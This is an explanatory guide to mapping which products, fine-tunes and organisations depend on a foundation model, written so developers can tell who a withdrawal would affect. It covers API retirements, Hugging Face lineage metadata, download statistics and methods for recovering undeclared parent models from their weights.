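# Mapping which products and models depend on a foundation model

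## What counts as depending on a model, and why to map it

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers use to build other models and products. Some foundation models are hosted on the servers of their provider or a reseller, and programs reach them through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for sending requests and receiving answers. Others are open-weight, so anyone can download the model's parameters, or weights, and run it themselves. Either kind can be used in many chatbots, coding tools and search engines, most of them made by companies other than the model's developer.

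A dependency map is a directed graph linking models to the models, products and organisations that rely on them. It helps AI developers work out who would be affected, and who would have to be told, if a model had to be switched off, a question they now face several times a year. In a current case, Anthropic told developers on 23 November 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 would leave its API on 22 January 2027, according to *Model deprecations*, the company's running list of retirement dates. This was Anthropic's fifth retirement announcement of the year, and it gave sixty days' notice, the minimum the company promises. Governments can act faster. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to disable two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch, as Stan reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

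Both cases are withdrawals, meaning that access to a model ends, whether by scheduled retirement or by sudden order. A dependant is a model, product or organisation that would stop working or need changing after a withdrawal.

### Five ways to depend on a model

Calling a hosted model is the clearest form of dependence. For example, IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one, as Cen, Gailmard and colleagues found in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Each request includes a model identifier, the exact name of the version requested, such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101. Once the provider retires that version, requests for it fail (Anthropic's API returns a "not found" error), and any feature that relied on the answer fails too unless its maker has built in a fallback. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that resells Claude, sets its own retirement schedule, so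 a model may remain available on one platform for a while after it is retired on another.

By contrast, a law firm that keeps a copy of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, on its own servers could still run it if Meta withdrew the model. The developer can take down the files and stop issuing updates, but it cannot disable a downloaded copy. But software that downloads the weights from a model-sharing site each time it starts would fail at its first restart after the files were taken down.

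Developers can also make a new model from an existing model's weights. They may train it further (fine-tuning), attach a small set of extra weights (an adapter), store the weights at lower precision (quantization) or combine several models (merging). *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu et al., 2024) gives the example of Stable Diffusion Reimagine, which Stability AI built by replacing the text encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion with an image encoder. If the original model is withdrawn, the effect on a derived model depends on where the weights are stored. A full fine-tune on someone's own disk still works, but an adapter works only for people who have kept the original model. A fine-tune made through a provider's API stays on the provider's servers and stops working when the provider stops serving it.

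Training a model on another model's outputs creates a weaker dependency. In 2023, researchers at Stanford made the chatbot model Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on answers generated by an OpenAI model. Alpaca contains none of OpenAI's weights and sends OpenAI no requests, so it would keep working if OpenAI shut that model down. The shutdown would instead affect anyone who planned to train on more of its outputs. These dependencies are hard to find afterwards because nothing in how the trained model runs identifies the model that generated its training data.

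Most organisations depend on a model only because they use a product that contains it. Make is a platform where customers build automated workflows, some of which call Claude. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, Make warned these customers that any workflow still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date, and asked them to pick a replacement. They could open a workflow to see which model it used, but people who search with Microsoft's Bing, which Bommasani and colleagues list as depending on GPT-4, can't check this. If a product's maker switches models before the old one is retired, users may notice nothing, or only slightly different answers.

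### The map as a graph

A dependency map is a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. The nodes are models, products and organisations, and each directed edge runs from one node to another that relies on it. Upstream means towards the start of a path and downstream means towards its end, so the terms are relative. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model is downstream of the model's developer and upstream of its own customers.

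This invented example has six nodes. A developer offers a base model through an API and as downloadable weights. A university publishes a medical fine-tune of it. A software firm runs the fine-tune inside an app that writes up doctors' notes, and a hospital uses the app. A second firm sells a help-desk tool that calls the base model through the API, and its customers are a retailer and the same hospital.

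| From | To | Kind of dependency | After the base model's withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Medical fine-tune | Derived model | Existing copies keep running |
| Medical fine-tune | Notes app | Runs downloaded weights | Keeps running |
| Notes app | Hospital | Uses the product | No change |
| Base model | Help-desk tool | Calls the hosted model | Requests fail at once |
| Help-desk tool | Retailer | Uses the product | Help desk down until the maker changes models |
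| Help-desk tool | Hospital | Uses the product | Help desk down until the maker changes models |

The base model has two direct dependants, the fine-tune and the help-desk tool, each one edge away. The notes app, the hospital and the retailer are indirect dependants, two or more edges away. Following every edge downstream from the base model until no new nodes remain finds all five. The hospital counts as one dependant even though two paths lead to it.

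Following edges produces the list of candidates, but you need to know the kind of each edge to tell what breaks. In the example, the whole help-desk branch fails on the day the base model is withdrawn, while the whole medical branch keeps working. The two halves of the opening question can also have different answers. If the developer withdrew the base model because of a dangerous defect, the fine-tune would probably have the defect too, so the hospital would need to hear about its notes app even though the app still works.

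Cen and colleagues draw the arrow from supplier to user, as above, while *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), a map of the open-source software used to build AI, draws it from the project that needs a package to the project that supplies it. Anyone joining such datasets has to check the direction, since a reversed arrow swaps supplier and user. Graphs can also contain cycles, closed loops in which nothing is clearly upstream. A cycle is hard to form between exact model versions, because the parent has to exist before the child, but easy to form between organisations. Cen and colleagues give the example of circular financing, where one company invests in a second, which invests in a third, which invests in the first.

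### Why the records run the wrong way

Providers of hosted models know their direct customers because every request comes through an account. Anthropic emails customers with active deployments on its own API about upcoming retirements. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI makes a similar promise, with at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. But these customer lists don't include everyone who depends on a model. Anthropic advises anyone who uses Claude through a cloud platform, even one that Anthropic operates, to look up retirement dates instead of relying on an email. The customers of customers hear about a retirement only if an intermediary tells them, as Make did. For downloaded weights, there may be no customer list.

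Beyond those first customers, nearly all records of dependence run upstream, from a product to its ingredients. The maker of an app knows which models the app uses. Someone who uploads a fine-tune to a model-sharing site may state which model it came from. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components of a single AI system. Anthropic lets each customer export a file of its own usage, broken down by API key and model. All of these help their holders see what they themselves rely on. When a model is to be withdrawn, the question is which products rely on it, and no single holder can answer that.

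Even the upstream records are incomplete. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* takes its edges from package managers, the tools that install a program's declared components, so it shows only the dependencies those tools can resolve. A program that calls a hosted model typically declares the provider's general-purpose client library. The model's name is in the code or a settings file, where the package manager doesn't read it.

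The remedy is to pool the records of many holders and invert them, so that "the notes app uses the medical fine-tune" becomes "the medical fine-tune has a dependant, the notes app". A computer can do this quickly, but gathering the records is hard. To trace the chain from the base model to the hospital through the notes app, a map needs the university's statement of what it fine-tuned, the app maker's list of components and the hospital's record of what it bought. Three organisations hold these records, and they may well use different names for the same thing. If the university's statement is missing, the map can't link the app or the hospital to the base model through this chain, however careful their own records are. The more records a chain needs, the more likely it is that one will be missing. If each of the three records had an 80% chance of reaching the pool, independently of the others,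 the whole chain would survive about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). A short list of dependants may therefore mean that few exist, or only that one record near the base model is missing.

### Ecosystem Graphs, an early public map

Ecosystem Graphs, which Bommasani and colleagues launched at Stanford in March 2023, was an early attempt at a public map of this kind. Its assets are datasets, models and applications, and its edges show which assets were used to build others. Each asset has an "ecosystem card" with details such as its developer, date and licence. The project began with 262 assets and had 568, from 117 organisations, by the time of the 2024 paper.

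A team compiled the public map by hand, going through new research papers every day and following the blogs, social media accounts and press coverage of known developers. Outsiders could propose entries, which a maintainer checked, and information was supposed to rest on a public source. For each asset, the annotators recorded its parents (the assets it depends on) rather than its dependants. Bommasani and colleagues explain that an asset's origins are easier to trace, because there may be nobody who knows everything built on a given model, and ChatGPT kept gaining dependants long after its release. Finding a model's dependants on the map therefore means searching for the assets that list it as a parent.

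The project was openly selective because Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, already held more than 150,000 models. It chose assets that were socially prominent, had outsized impact or represented a wider class. It also merged closely related assets, giving all sizes of Llama 3 a single node. This suits a survey but is awkward for withdrawal, where the order or retirement notice usually applies to one exact version. The project used the term "dark matter" for assets and links that must exist but that nobody has disclosed. Applications were the worst case, because companies would advertise a product as using generative AI, or OpenAI's models, without specifying which model. Any later map could copy the annotators' practice of entering "Unknown" where a fact must exist but is not public, and "None" where they had looked for something that might not exist and had not found it.

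The missing applications matter most when a model is withdrawn, because the products built on it stop working. Between the launch and the 2024 paper, the number of models in the graph rose from 128 to 359, while the number of applications rose only from 70 to 97. This gap more likely reflects what companies announce than foundation models actually growing faster in number than the products built on them. The graph's two best-known users also had little need for its data on applications. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority used it to see which developers released the most models and how openly, and the 2024 AI Index, an annual statistical report, used it to track trends in models by number, sector, country, developer and type of release.

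Bommasani and colleagues had something like withdrawal in mind when they compared AI with the car industry, where the US road safety regulator has recalled more than 390 million cars since 1966 and can trace faults in different makes to a shared part. They asked how the developers of Stable Diffusion, the firms that built on it and those firms' users would find out if LAION-5B, the image collection used to train Stable Diffusion, proved to be poisoned. They knew of no body that could organise such a recall. They also warned that conclusions from their own graph might take too little account of the assets it did not track.

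The map now looks dormant. The 2024 paper describes weekly updates and reports that more than 50 assets were added in one week of May 2024. The *Ecosystem Graphs* code repository, kept by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), was last updated on 24 January 2025, and CRFM's list of repositories still showed that date in March 2026. The repository's introduction nevertheless describes the project as an "ongoing effort". Researchers still use the data as a historical record. For example, *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) uses 418 models from a March 2025 snapshot. That snapshot does not cover later models such as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025.

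Two researchers who worked on Ecosystem Graphs have since worked on a much larger map. Cen and colleagues start from 36 model providers, search the web month by month for news and company announcements, and use a language model to extract the relationships. The map, which runs up to October 2026, covers more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations and other actors. The extraction seems accurate. In a random check of 50 relationships, the researchers confirmed 45 in every field they examined, found one with the wrong status and could not check the other four, in some cases because the web page had gone. The map is incomplete, however, because private deals never appear, and its data are densest around the big providers.

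The larger drawback for withdrawal is that the nodes are organisations rather than models. One entry shows that ByteDance gets access to OpenAI's language models through a Microsoft Azure licence, which identifies the supplier and the reseller but not the model. Longer paths are harder still to interpret. Counting supply relationships alone, Cen and colleagues find 852 organisations within two steps downstream of OpenAI. Because OpenAI supplies Microsoft, a firm that rents only computing power from Microsoft could be one of them, even if it uses no OpenAI model. For the retirement in January, a map like this can suggest which companies to ask about Claude Opus 4.5, but it can't show which of them call it.

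## Tracing derived models through Hugging Face lineage records

Uploaders to the Hugging Face Hub, a model-sharing site, can declare which model they started from, and anyone can read those declarations. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected the records of 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026 and found 750,495 with a usable link to another model. Each node in their graph is a single published model, which makes it more detailed than a map of companies. These links can't show who calls Claude Opus 4.5, because Anthropic has not released its weights, but they are the best place to start for a model with downloadable weights.

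### What the Hub stores

Each model on the Hub has a repository, a folder of files whose name combines the owner and the model, such as Qwen/Qwen3-8B. The folder's README file, if it has one, is the model card. It contains a block of structured metadata followed by text for human readers. The metadata field base_model records the model's lineage. According to Hugging Face's current documentation, *Model Cards*, this field takes one repository name, or a list of names if the model is a merge. People and software both supply the other fields that matter for lineage.

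| Field | Who supplies it | Use in a lineage search |
|---|---|---|
| base_model | The uploader, or the software library that uploads the model | Gives the parent or parents |
| base_model_relation | The uploader; if it is blank, the Hub infers the type | Separates fine-tunes, adapters, quantizations and merges |
| new_version | The uploader | Links to a newer release, which is not a parent |
| Tags starting with base_model | The Hub, mainly from the card's metadata | Searchable copy of the parent and relation |
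| Model tree | The Hub | Shows a model's ancestors and counts its direct children |

The Hub can infer the wrong type of relation. For example, it lists hipfire's and basecompute's quantizations (low-precision versions) of Qwen3-8B as fine-tunes. Hipfire is a program for running models on AMD graphics cards, and basecompute's version, also named *Qwen3-8B*, is for Apple computers. An uploader can prevent this error by filling in base_model_relation.

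Such errors matter most for adapters, which can't run without the original model and are the most common derived models on the Hub. Wei and colleagues count 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tunes, 124,908 quantizations and 14,455 merges. An adapter also needs the exact version it was trained on, and *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* warns that loading it onto another version produces undefined behaviour. The lineage record doesn't identify that version, because base_model holds only the repository's name and a developer can replace the files in that repository.

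*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes the Hub's field for declaring a parent model as optional and unverified, so the accuracy of a lineage record depends on the uploader's memory and honesty.

### Finding every descendant

The first step is to fetch the metadata. The list_models function, documented in Hugging Face's *Search the Hub*, returns the Hub's models and accepts filters. To trace a single family, you can request all models tagged with the chosen parent, then repeat the request for each model found. For many families, downloading all the metadata once is easier. The metadata for the 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) took up only about 500 megabytes, or about 10 gigabytes with the text of the model cards. A program can also request the properties baseModels and childrenModelCount for each model, according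 to Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.hf_api*. The childrenModelCount property is useful for checking a finished search.

Several fields may contain the parent's name, so the search needs an order of preference. Wei and colleagues checked the tags first, then the configuration file that comes with an adapter, and then the card's own fields, moving on only when they found no parent. The adapter file is somewhat reliable because software uses it to find the original weights, so a wrong name there tends to cause a visible failure.

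Other files offer weaker clues about a model's parent. For example, the configuration file of the chatbot bigjoedata/rockchatbot, reproduced in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026), still contains the name microsoft/DialoGPT-small. The text of the model card can also help. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a simple program extracted every model name from the card, and the right parent was among them in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases. The map should mark names from either source as candidates to check.

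The second step is to resolve old names. Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* explains that owners can rename a repository or transfer it to an organisation, but the cards of its descendants may still contain the old name. The old address redirects to the new one, according to a reply in Wang's *How can I share or mirror existing model I uploaded to my organization?*, a thread on the Hub's forum, so a program can look up each parent and store its current name. If the lookup fails, the owner may have deleted the repository or made it private. Outsiders can't tell which, because a private repository also returns a "not found" error.

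A missing parent model should stay in the graph as a placeholder. Suppose the university in the earlier example deleted its medical fine-tune after someone had published a quantization of it. The quantization's card would still name the fine-tune, but the fine-tune's card, which linked to the base model, would be gone. A copy of the metadata saved before the deletion would restore that link, so anyone who may need the map should save dated copies regularly.

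The remaining steps build the graph and search it:

```
for each model record on the Hub:
    child = current name of the model
    for each declared parent:              # a merge has several
        parent = current name, or a placeholder if it is gone
        if parent == child: report an error
        else: add (child, relation) to children[parent]

found = {target}
queue = [target]
while queue is not empty:
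    model = take the first item from queue
    for each (child, relation) in children[model]:
        save the edge model -> child with its relation
        if child is not in found:
            add child to found and to queue
return found without target, and the saved edges
```

The search expands each model only once, even if several paths lead to it, so it doesn't count merged models more than once or loop forever on a cycle. It saves every edge because a model may be related to the family in more than one way, for example as a fine-tune of one member and a merge involving another.

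A merge counts as a descendant of all its parents. A program that records only the first listed parent will leave the merge out of the other parents' families. Because a merge can belong to several families, adding up their sizes counts some models twice. The "merge" label also covers models that aren't merges in the usual sense. In the graph by Wei and colleagues, Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B has that label because its parents include an image encoder from Google and the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These have quite different structures, so Nvidia presumably joined them as components instead of averaging their weights.

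Merges also connect unrelated model families. The largest connected piece of the graph contains 299,490 models, 43.7% of the total, including Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B. Models in the same piece don't necessarily depend on each other, so a search for a model's dependents must go only from parent to child. Wei and colleagues draw their arrows from child to parent, so the search has to follow them in reverse.

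For example, the parent of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Alibaba's Qwen team, is Qwen3-8B-Base. In August 2026, the model tree on hipfire's page listed 1,966 direct fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B, up from 1,802 on basecompute's page in July. The tree on LM Studio's *Qwen3 8B GGUF*, a quantized copy, listed 191 quantizations in March.

These figures leave out indirect descendants. For example, the card of kitten-kitkat's *Uploaded finetuned model* lists a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-8B from Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, as its starting point. If the lineage record matches the card, the model is two steps below Qwen3-8B, and a list of direct children omits it. A search from Qwen3-8B also misses the other sizes of Qwen3. Laufer and colleagues note that developers often publish each size as a separate base model, and Wei and colleagues point out that the Hub may not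 show a link between Qwen2 and Qwen3 either. Anyone withdrawing a whole generation of models would need to run a separate search from each of its base models.

### How large and deep the families are

Laufer and colleagues made the most detailed study of these families. They linked models to their declared parents and compared the licences, languages, tasks and model cards of relatives. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 children, 5 were fine-tunes and 13 were quantizations, and only 2 of the fine-tunes had children of their own. The model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs. Some families reached nearly 40 generations when the researchers counted only the first parent of each merge.

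Most lineages are much shorter. Excluding adapters, quantizations and merges, Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tune, 40,922 chains of two such links and 10,965 chains of three. Each fine-tune in this count has a single parent, so about 21% of fine-tunes started from another fine-tune, and about 6% had at least three steps of fine-tuning behind them. A search that stopped at the root's direct children would miss that 21%. The true share is probably higher, because each missing record splits a long chain into shorter ones.

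The deeper generations descend from relatively few intermediate models. In the graph by Wei and colleagues, only 29,286 models, about 4%, have both a parent and descendants. Checking these models by hand, starting with those that have the most descendants, would improve a map far more than checking the same number of models chosen at random.

A model's licence does not reliably show its ancestry. Across 320,065 links between parent and child models, Laufer and colleagues found that 15% of children had a different licence from their parent, usually a permissive one in place of a restrictive or commercial one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include the licence terms. Yet when a child of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's restrictions. The researchers suggest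 that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. Upload templates with a default licence could also lead to such changes. If Google searched for Gemma's descendants by licence, it would miss those with a different one, and users of those models may never have seen Gemma's terms.

On average, a parent's model card is about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derived models have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated", so reading the text for clues is less useful further down a lineage. Automation can help with tracing, though, because the library that writes the card can also fill in the parent.

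### Whose models others build on

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) added download data from Hugging Face's internal logs for June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the researchers work at Hugging Face. The team counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

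To find out which models were derived from others, the team took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, which gave 2,875 different models accounting for 49.6% of all downloads. Rather than rely on the Hub's metadata, four trained annotators looked for each model's parent in its card and, where necessary, in papers and code repositories. They counted a model as derived only if it had inherited weights, not just an architecture. The team reviewed the annotations regularly to keep accuracy above 90%. This is much better evidence than unchecked metadata, but it covers only the most popular models, whose documentation is probably better than average.

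In this sample, models made by supervised fine-tuning accounted for 21% of downloads, those made by further pretraining for 16%, and quantizations for 4%. Another 7% went to models produced by at least two rounds of derivation, according to the researchers' summary.

Longpre and colleagues also credited each download of a derived model to the developer of its base model. On this measure, Google, Meta and OpenAI once dominated, but by 2025 more than half of downloads traced back to developers outside the top 20. To reach the original developers of most open models in use, a government would therefore have to deal with many small developers as well as a few large firms.

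Counting downloads by uploader gives different results. Among models created in the year to August 2025, those uploaded by Chinese organisations received 17.1% of downloads, those uploaded by American organisations 15.8%, and those uploaded by individuals whom the researchers did not assign to a country 33.8%. The most downloaded account was lmstudio-community, with 16.4%, ahead of DeepSeek (9.6%) and Qwen (4.6%). It repackages other developers' models to run efficiently on personal computers. Together with two similar accounts, comfy and mlx-community, it received over 22% of downloads. If a developer took down its own repository, the copies held by these three accounts would stay online, so the people who run the accounts should be among the first to hear of a withdrawal.

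### What downloads and descendant counts measure

Download counts on the Hub don't show how many users a model has, so ranking dependants by downloads can mislead. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the Hub counts requests for particular files, by default a small configuration file. It includes requests that check the file's details without fetching it. A server that makes such a check every time it starts can add to the count all year without downloading the model again. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* states that the public counts, unlike those of Longpre and colleagues, are not deduplicated by user. Publishers can get logs of unique downloaders only through an add-on to the Hub's Enterprise Plus plan.

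Automated downloads can keep an obsolete model near the top of the rankings. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automated tests download Meta's small OPT-125M model although few people use it. To filter out such traffic, they exclude downloads of models more than a year old from most of their results. This is reasonable for studying trends, but it could mislead someone planning to withdraw a model, because a hospital or bank may well keep using the same model for years. The vLLM tests also depend on OPT-125M and would fail if Meta took the files down, though changing the model's name in the tests would probably fix them.

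The download count can also be too low, because a company may download a model once and copy it to a thousand machines. The Hub shows no download figure for hipfire's version of Qwen3-8B, which users fetch with hipfire's own command. The catalogue page for LM Studio's *qwen3 8b* shows 823,400 downloads, but adding these to the Hub's figures might count some downloads twice, because LM Studio also publishes its copies on the Hub.

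Even the all-time download totals can fall. A user of the Hub's forum reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) that the count for Qwen3.5-4B had fallen from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days of June 2026, and that the count for DeepSeek-V4-Pro had dropped by 10.4%. Hugging Face staff replied that this was a known issue. Anyone who estimates new downloads by subtracting one day's total from the next should treat a negative result as a correction to the counter.

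Quantized copies can inflate descendant counts. Many people quantize the same popular model, often to nearly the same precision, and Hugging Face recommends a separate repository for quantized versions. By August 2026, the model tree on lokeshe09's *Qwen3.8-27B-INT8* showed 482 quantizations of a single Qwen model. These are alternative packages of one model, so a product that needs one of them could probably switch to another.

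Other descendants look like abandoned experiments, but each adds as much to the count of fine-tunes as a widely deployed model does. One of the 2,625 fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that the Hub listed in June 2026 was githubear's *Qwen-2.5-7B-BLOCK-FT*. It had an empty model card and four downloads in the past month, and the Hub listed its size as 333,000 parameters, compared with about 7 billion for its parent.

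Duplicates can make the count of derived models too high for a root model and too low for the models beneath it. In April 2025, Rombodawg's *Rombos-LLM-V2.5-Qwen-7b* had 15 merges and 5 quantizations below it. Rombo-Org's *Rombo LLM V2.5 Qwen 7b*, which appears to be the same model, had 7 merges and 8 quantizations. If so, the root gains two children instead of one, and neither copy's count shows how widely people reuse the model.

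Downloads and descendants also rank models differently. In the snapshot by Laufer and colleagues, FLUX.1-dev had the most children, but the most downloaded model was Falconsai/nsfw_image_detection, which detects explicit images. Websites could rely on such a model for moderation without anyone publishing a new model based on it. When a model is withdrawn, descendant counts are most useful for estimating how many repositories to inspect, and download counts for deciding which to inspect first. Counting the affected products requires evidence from the products themselves.

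### Signs of a faulty lineage graph

Orphans, which are derived models with no recorded parent, are by far the most common fault. *TensorDex* (2026), a paper on storing models efficiently, found lineage tags on only 25.8% of the Hub's 2,751,212 repositories in March 2026, though some of the rest are originals. An orphan with children is especially misleading because it looks like a foundation model. Wei and colleagues classify 61,386 models as base models, but some are probably fine-tunes whose uploaders left the parent field blank. A supposed root is worth checking if its name contains the name of a well-known model, or if it was uploaded by an individual with no other large models.

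Uploaders sometimes declare the root model instead of the immediate parent. Rombodawg's card describes a merge of Qwen's base and instruct models, but the model tree shows a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B alone. A search from Qwen2.5-7B still finds the model, but if Alibaba withdrew only the instruct version, a search from that version would miss the merge and everything derived from it. A program can find such cases by comparing the parent in the metadata with the model names in the card's text and listing any disagreements for a person to check.

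Copied metadata is harder to spot. According to *TensorDex*, users often copy metadata from other repositories or edit fields in ways that break the true lineage. Warning signs include identical cards on two unrelated uploads and a parent whose architecture or size doesn't match the child's, although an adapter is normally much smaller than the model it modifies. A declared parent that isn't a repository name, such as a folder path on the uploader's computer, is easy to detect, and no lookup will resolve it.

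A cycle of parent links must contain at least one false link, since a parent has to exist before its child. In the simplest case, a model's record names the model itself as its parent, and Wei and colleagues deleted these links. In longer cycles, creation dates can help to identify the false link, but the Hub began recording them only on 2 March 2022 and gave every earlier model that same date. A later date shows when someone created the repository, which may be long after they trained the model.

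Setting suspicious links aside is safer than deleting them. Wei and colleagues started with 750,495 linked models, and their final network has 685,139, so cleaning removed at least 65,000. They dropped self-references, as well as links where they could identify the parent but not the type of derivation. Dropping these untyped links makes sense for a study that compares types, but a model with a known parent is still a possible dependant, so a withdrawal map should keep it and mark its type "Unknown".

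## Recovering parent models that were never declared

A search of the Hugging Face Hub's lineage records misses derived models whose uploaders declared no parent. You may still be able to identify the parent from the model card's text, the weights or, if a product hides its model, the product's answers alone.

### How much is missing

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) reports an early audit of what model cards reveal about ancestry. Of more than 800,000 models, about 290,000 had no card. The researchers used the language model Llama 3 to read the other 510,000 or so cards and found that about 35% had no useful information about the original model. Many of the remaining 330,000 or so named only the root of the family. After checking 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the 330,000, or about 165,000, named the actual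 parent.

The Hub has more than tripled in size since then, but its documentation has improved little. In 2025, Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models, compared with 64% in the earlier audit. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found a base_model tag on 29.6% of 1,922,385 models in August 2025, and the two counts from early 2026 in the previous section were about 29% and 26%. All three tag percentages include original models, which have no parent to declare. The share of derived models with a declared parent must therefore be higher, but calculating it requires knowing which of the undeclared models are derived.

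Ajibode and colleagues found that more than half of the entries for a model's licence and for its method of derivation were empty in their January 2025 snapshot of the Hub. They trained classifiers to guess the missing entries from a model's tags and from the names of the settings in its configuration file. Filling the gaps for 167,089 language models raised the number of lineage chains with a known method of derivation from 31,795 to 131,788. This could help with links whose type is "Unknown", but it doesn't help identify the parent.

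The easiest way to recover an undeclared parent model is to look for model names in the text of the model's card, which finds the right parent in about half of test cases. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* also tested a program that ignores the card and predicts each parent from the pattern of other links in the graph. It ranked the right parent first in 44% of cases. Listing the names from the card first and using the program to rank everything else raised the average score from 0.55 to 0.83, where 1 would mean that the right parent always came first.

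### Reading a family tree from the weights

Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's weights and usually changes them only slightly, whereas two models trained separately from scratch have very different weights, even if they share an architecture. Horwitz and colleagues used this difference to reconstruct whole families of models without any documentation.

Their program first measures the distance between every pair of models. For each layer, it calculates the size of the difference between the two sets of weights (the square root of the sum of the squared differences), then averages over the layers. It puts models a short distance apart in the same family. In a test family of 21 models, the distance between two models had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of links between them. LoRA, a common way of training an adapter, changes each layer by a matrix of low rank, meaning one built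 from a few simple patterns. For LoRA models, the program therefore measures the rank of the difference instead of its size. Without this adjustment, accuracy on one set of LoRA models fell from 100% to 78%.

The distance between two models doesn't show which came first, because it is the same in both directions. The program infers the order from kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest. Horwitz and colleagues found that the kurtosis of a model's weights rises during general training and falls during fine-tuning on a narrower task. If one model is a fine-tune of the other, the one with the higher kurtosis is probably the parent. The user has to know which kind of training took place, because if one model was made by giving the other more general training, the parent is probably the one with the lower kurtosis.

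Finally, a spanning-tree algorithm links the models into a family tree, giving every model except the root exactly one parent and minimizing the total weight of the links. A link's weight is the distance between the two models, plus a penalty if the link runs the wrong way according to their kurtosis.

Suppose that A, B, C and D are four related models with these invented measurements:

| | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Distance to D | Kurtosis score |
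|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 3 | 4 | 90 |
| B | 2 | – | 4 | 2 | 80 |
| C | 3 | 4 | – | 5 | 75 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 5 | – | 70 |

The shortest way to connect all four models is to link A with B, B with D, and A with C, for a total distance of 7. Any of the four could still be the root. Suppose each link that runs from lower to higher kurtosis adds a penalty of 1. If A is the root, no link does, and the total stays at 7. If B or C is the root, one link does, and the total is 8. If D is the root, two links do, and the total is 9. The algorithm therefore makes A the parent of B and C, and B the parent of D. Horwitz and colleagues got almost the same results with a wide range of penalties, so the exact value hardly matters.

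To test the method, they fine-tuned families of 21 models from each of five unrelated image models with the same architecture. They gave the program the number of families, and it sorted the models into the right ones every time. It then found the right parent for 94% of the fully fine-tuned models and 96% to 100% of those fine-tuned with LoRA. For families that mixed the two, the paper reports 83% in its results table and 90% in its text. Accuracy was 79% in a deeper family of 121 models. Quantizing half the models in a family lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The researchers also tried the method on five real versions of Stable Diffusion. It got one link wrong, identifying version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3 instead of its sibling.

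These results are good, but most are for image models of about 86 million parameters, far smaller than a modern language model. Comparing every pair of models on the Hub this way would also take a great deal of storage and computing power.

Bin Adil and Aamir made it possible to run the comparison on a laptop. Their tool, modelDNA, reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of the roughly 15 gigabytes of weights in a 7-billion-parameter language model. It samples the same positions in every model's weights, so it can compare any two models of the same shape. It checks each new model against a stored set of 37 foundation models. In a test on 15 models from the Hub, it identified the right parent for all 13 that had one among the candidates, and it raised no false alarms in 107 wrong pairings. But the test was so small that a tool that missed one parent in five would still have about a 5% chance of getting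 all 13 right (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055).

The tool can also work out what went into a merge. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parents' weights, so samples from the merged model are roughly the same weighted average of samples from its parents. For one merge with a published recipe, the estimated proportions were within 0.011 of the true ones. This could recover parents that an uploader left out, provided someone has already sampled them.

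A scan takes about two minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, one computer would need 11 years to scan all 2.9 million models on the Hub, although many are smaller and would take less time. It makes sense to read the model cards first, then scan only the models that declare no parent and have many descendants or downloads.

### Checking a suspected parent

Sometimes only one pair of models is in question, as when a developer suspects that a rival's model is a fine-tune of its own. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, January 2026) presents a test for this that needs the weights of both models.

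The test subtracts the suspected child's weights from the parent's and adds the result to the weights the parent's own training started from. The resulting third model represents what fine-tuning changed. All three models then answer the same questions. If the child came from the parent, its answers and the third model's answers should together account for the parent's. A small neural network, trained on pairs of models with a known relationship, turns this comparison into a similarity score. The score is generally above 0.7 for a parent and its child, and mostly below 0.2 for unrelated models.

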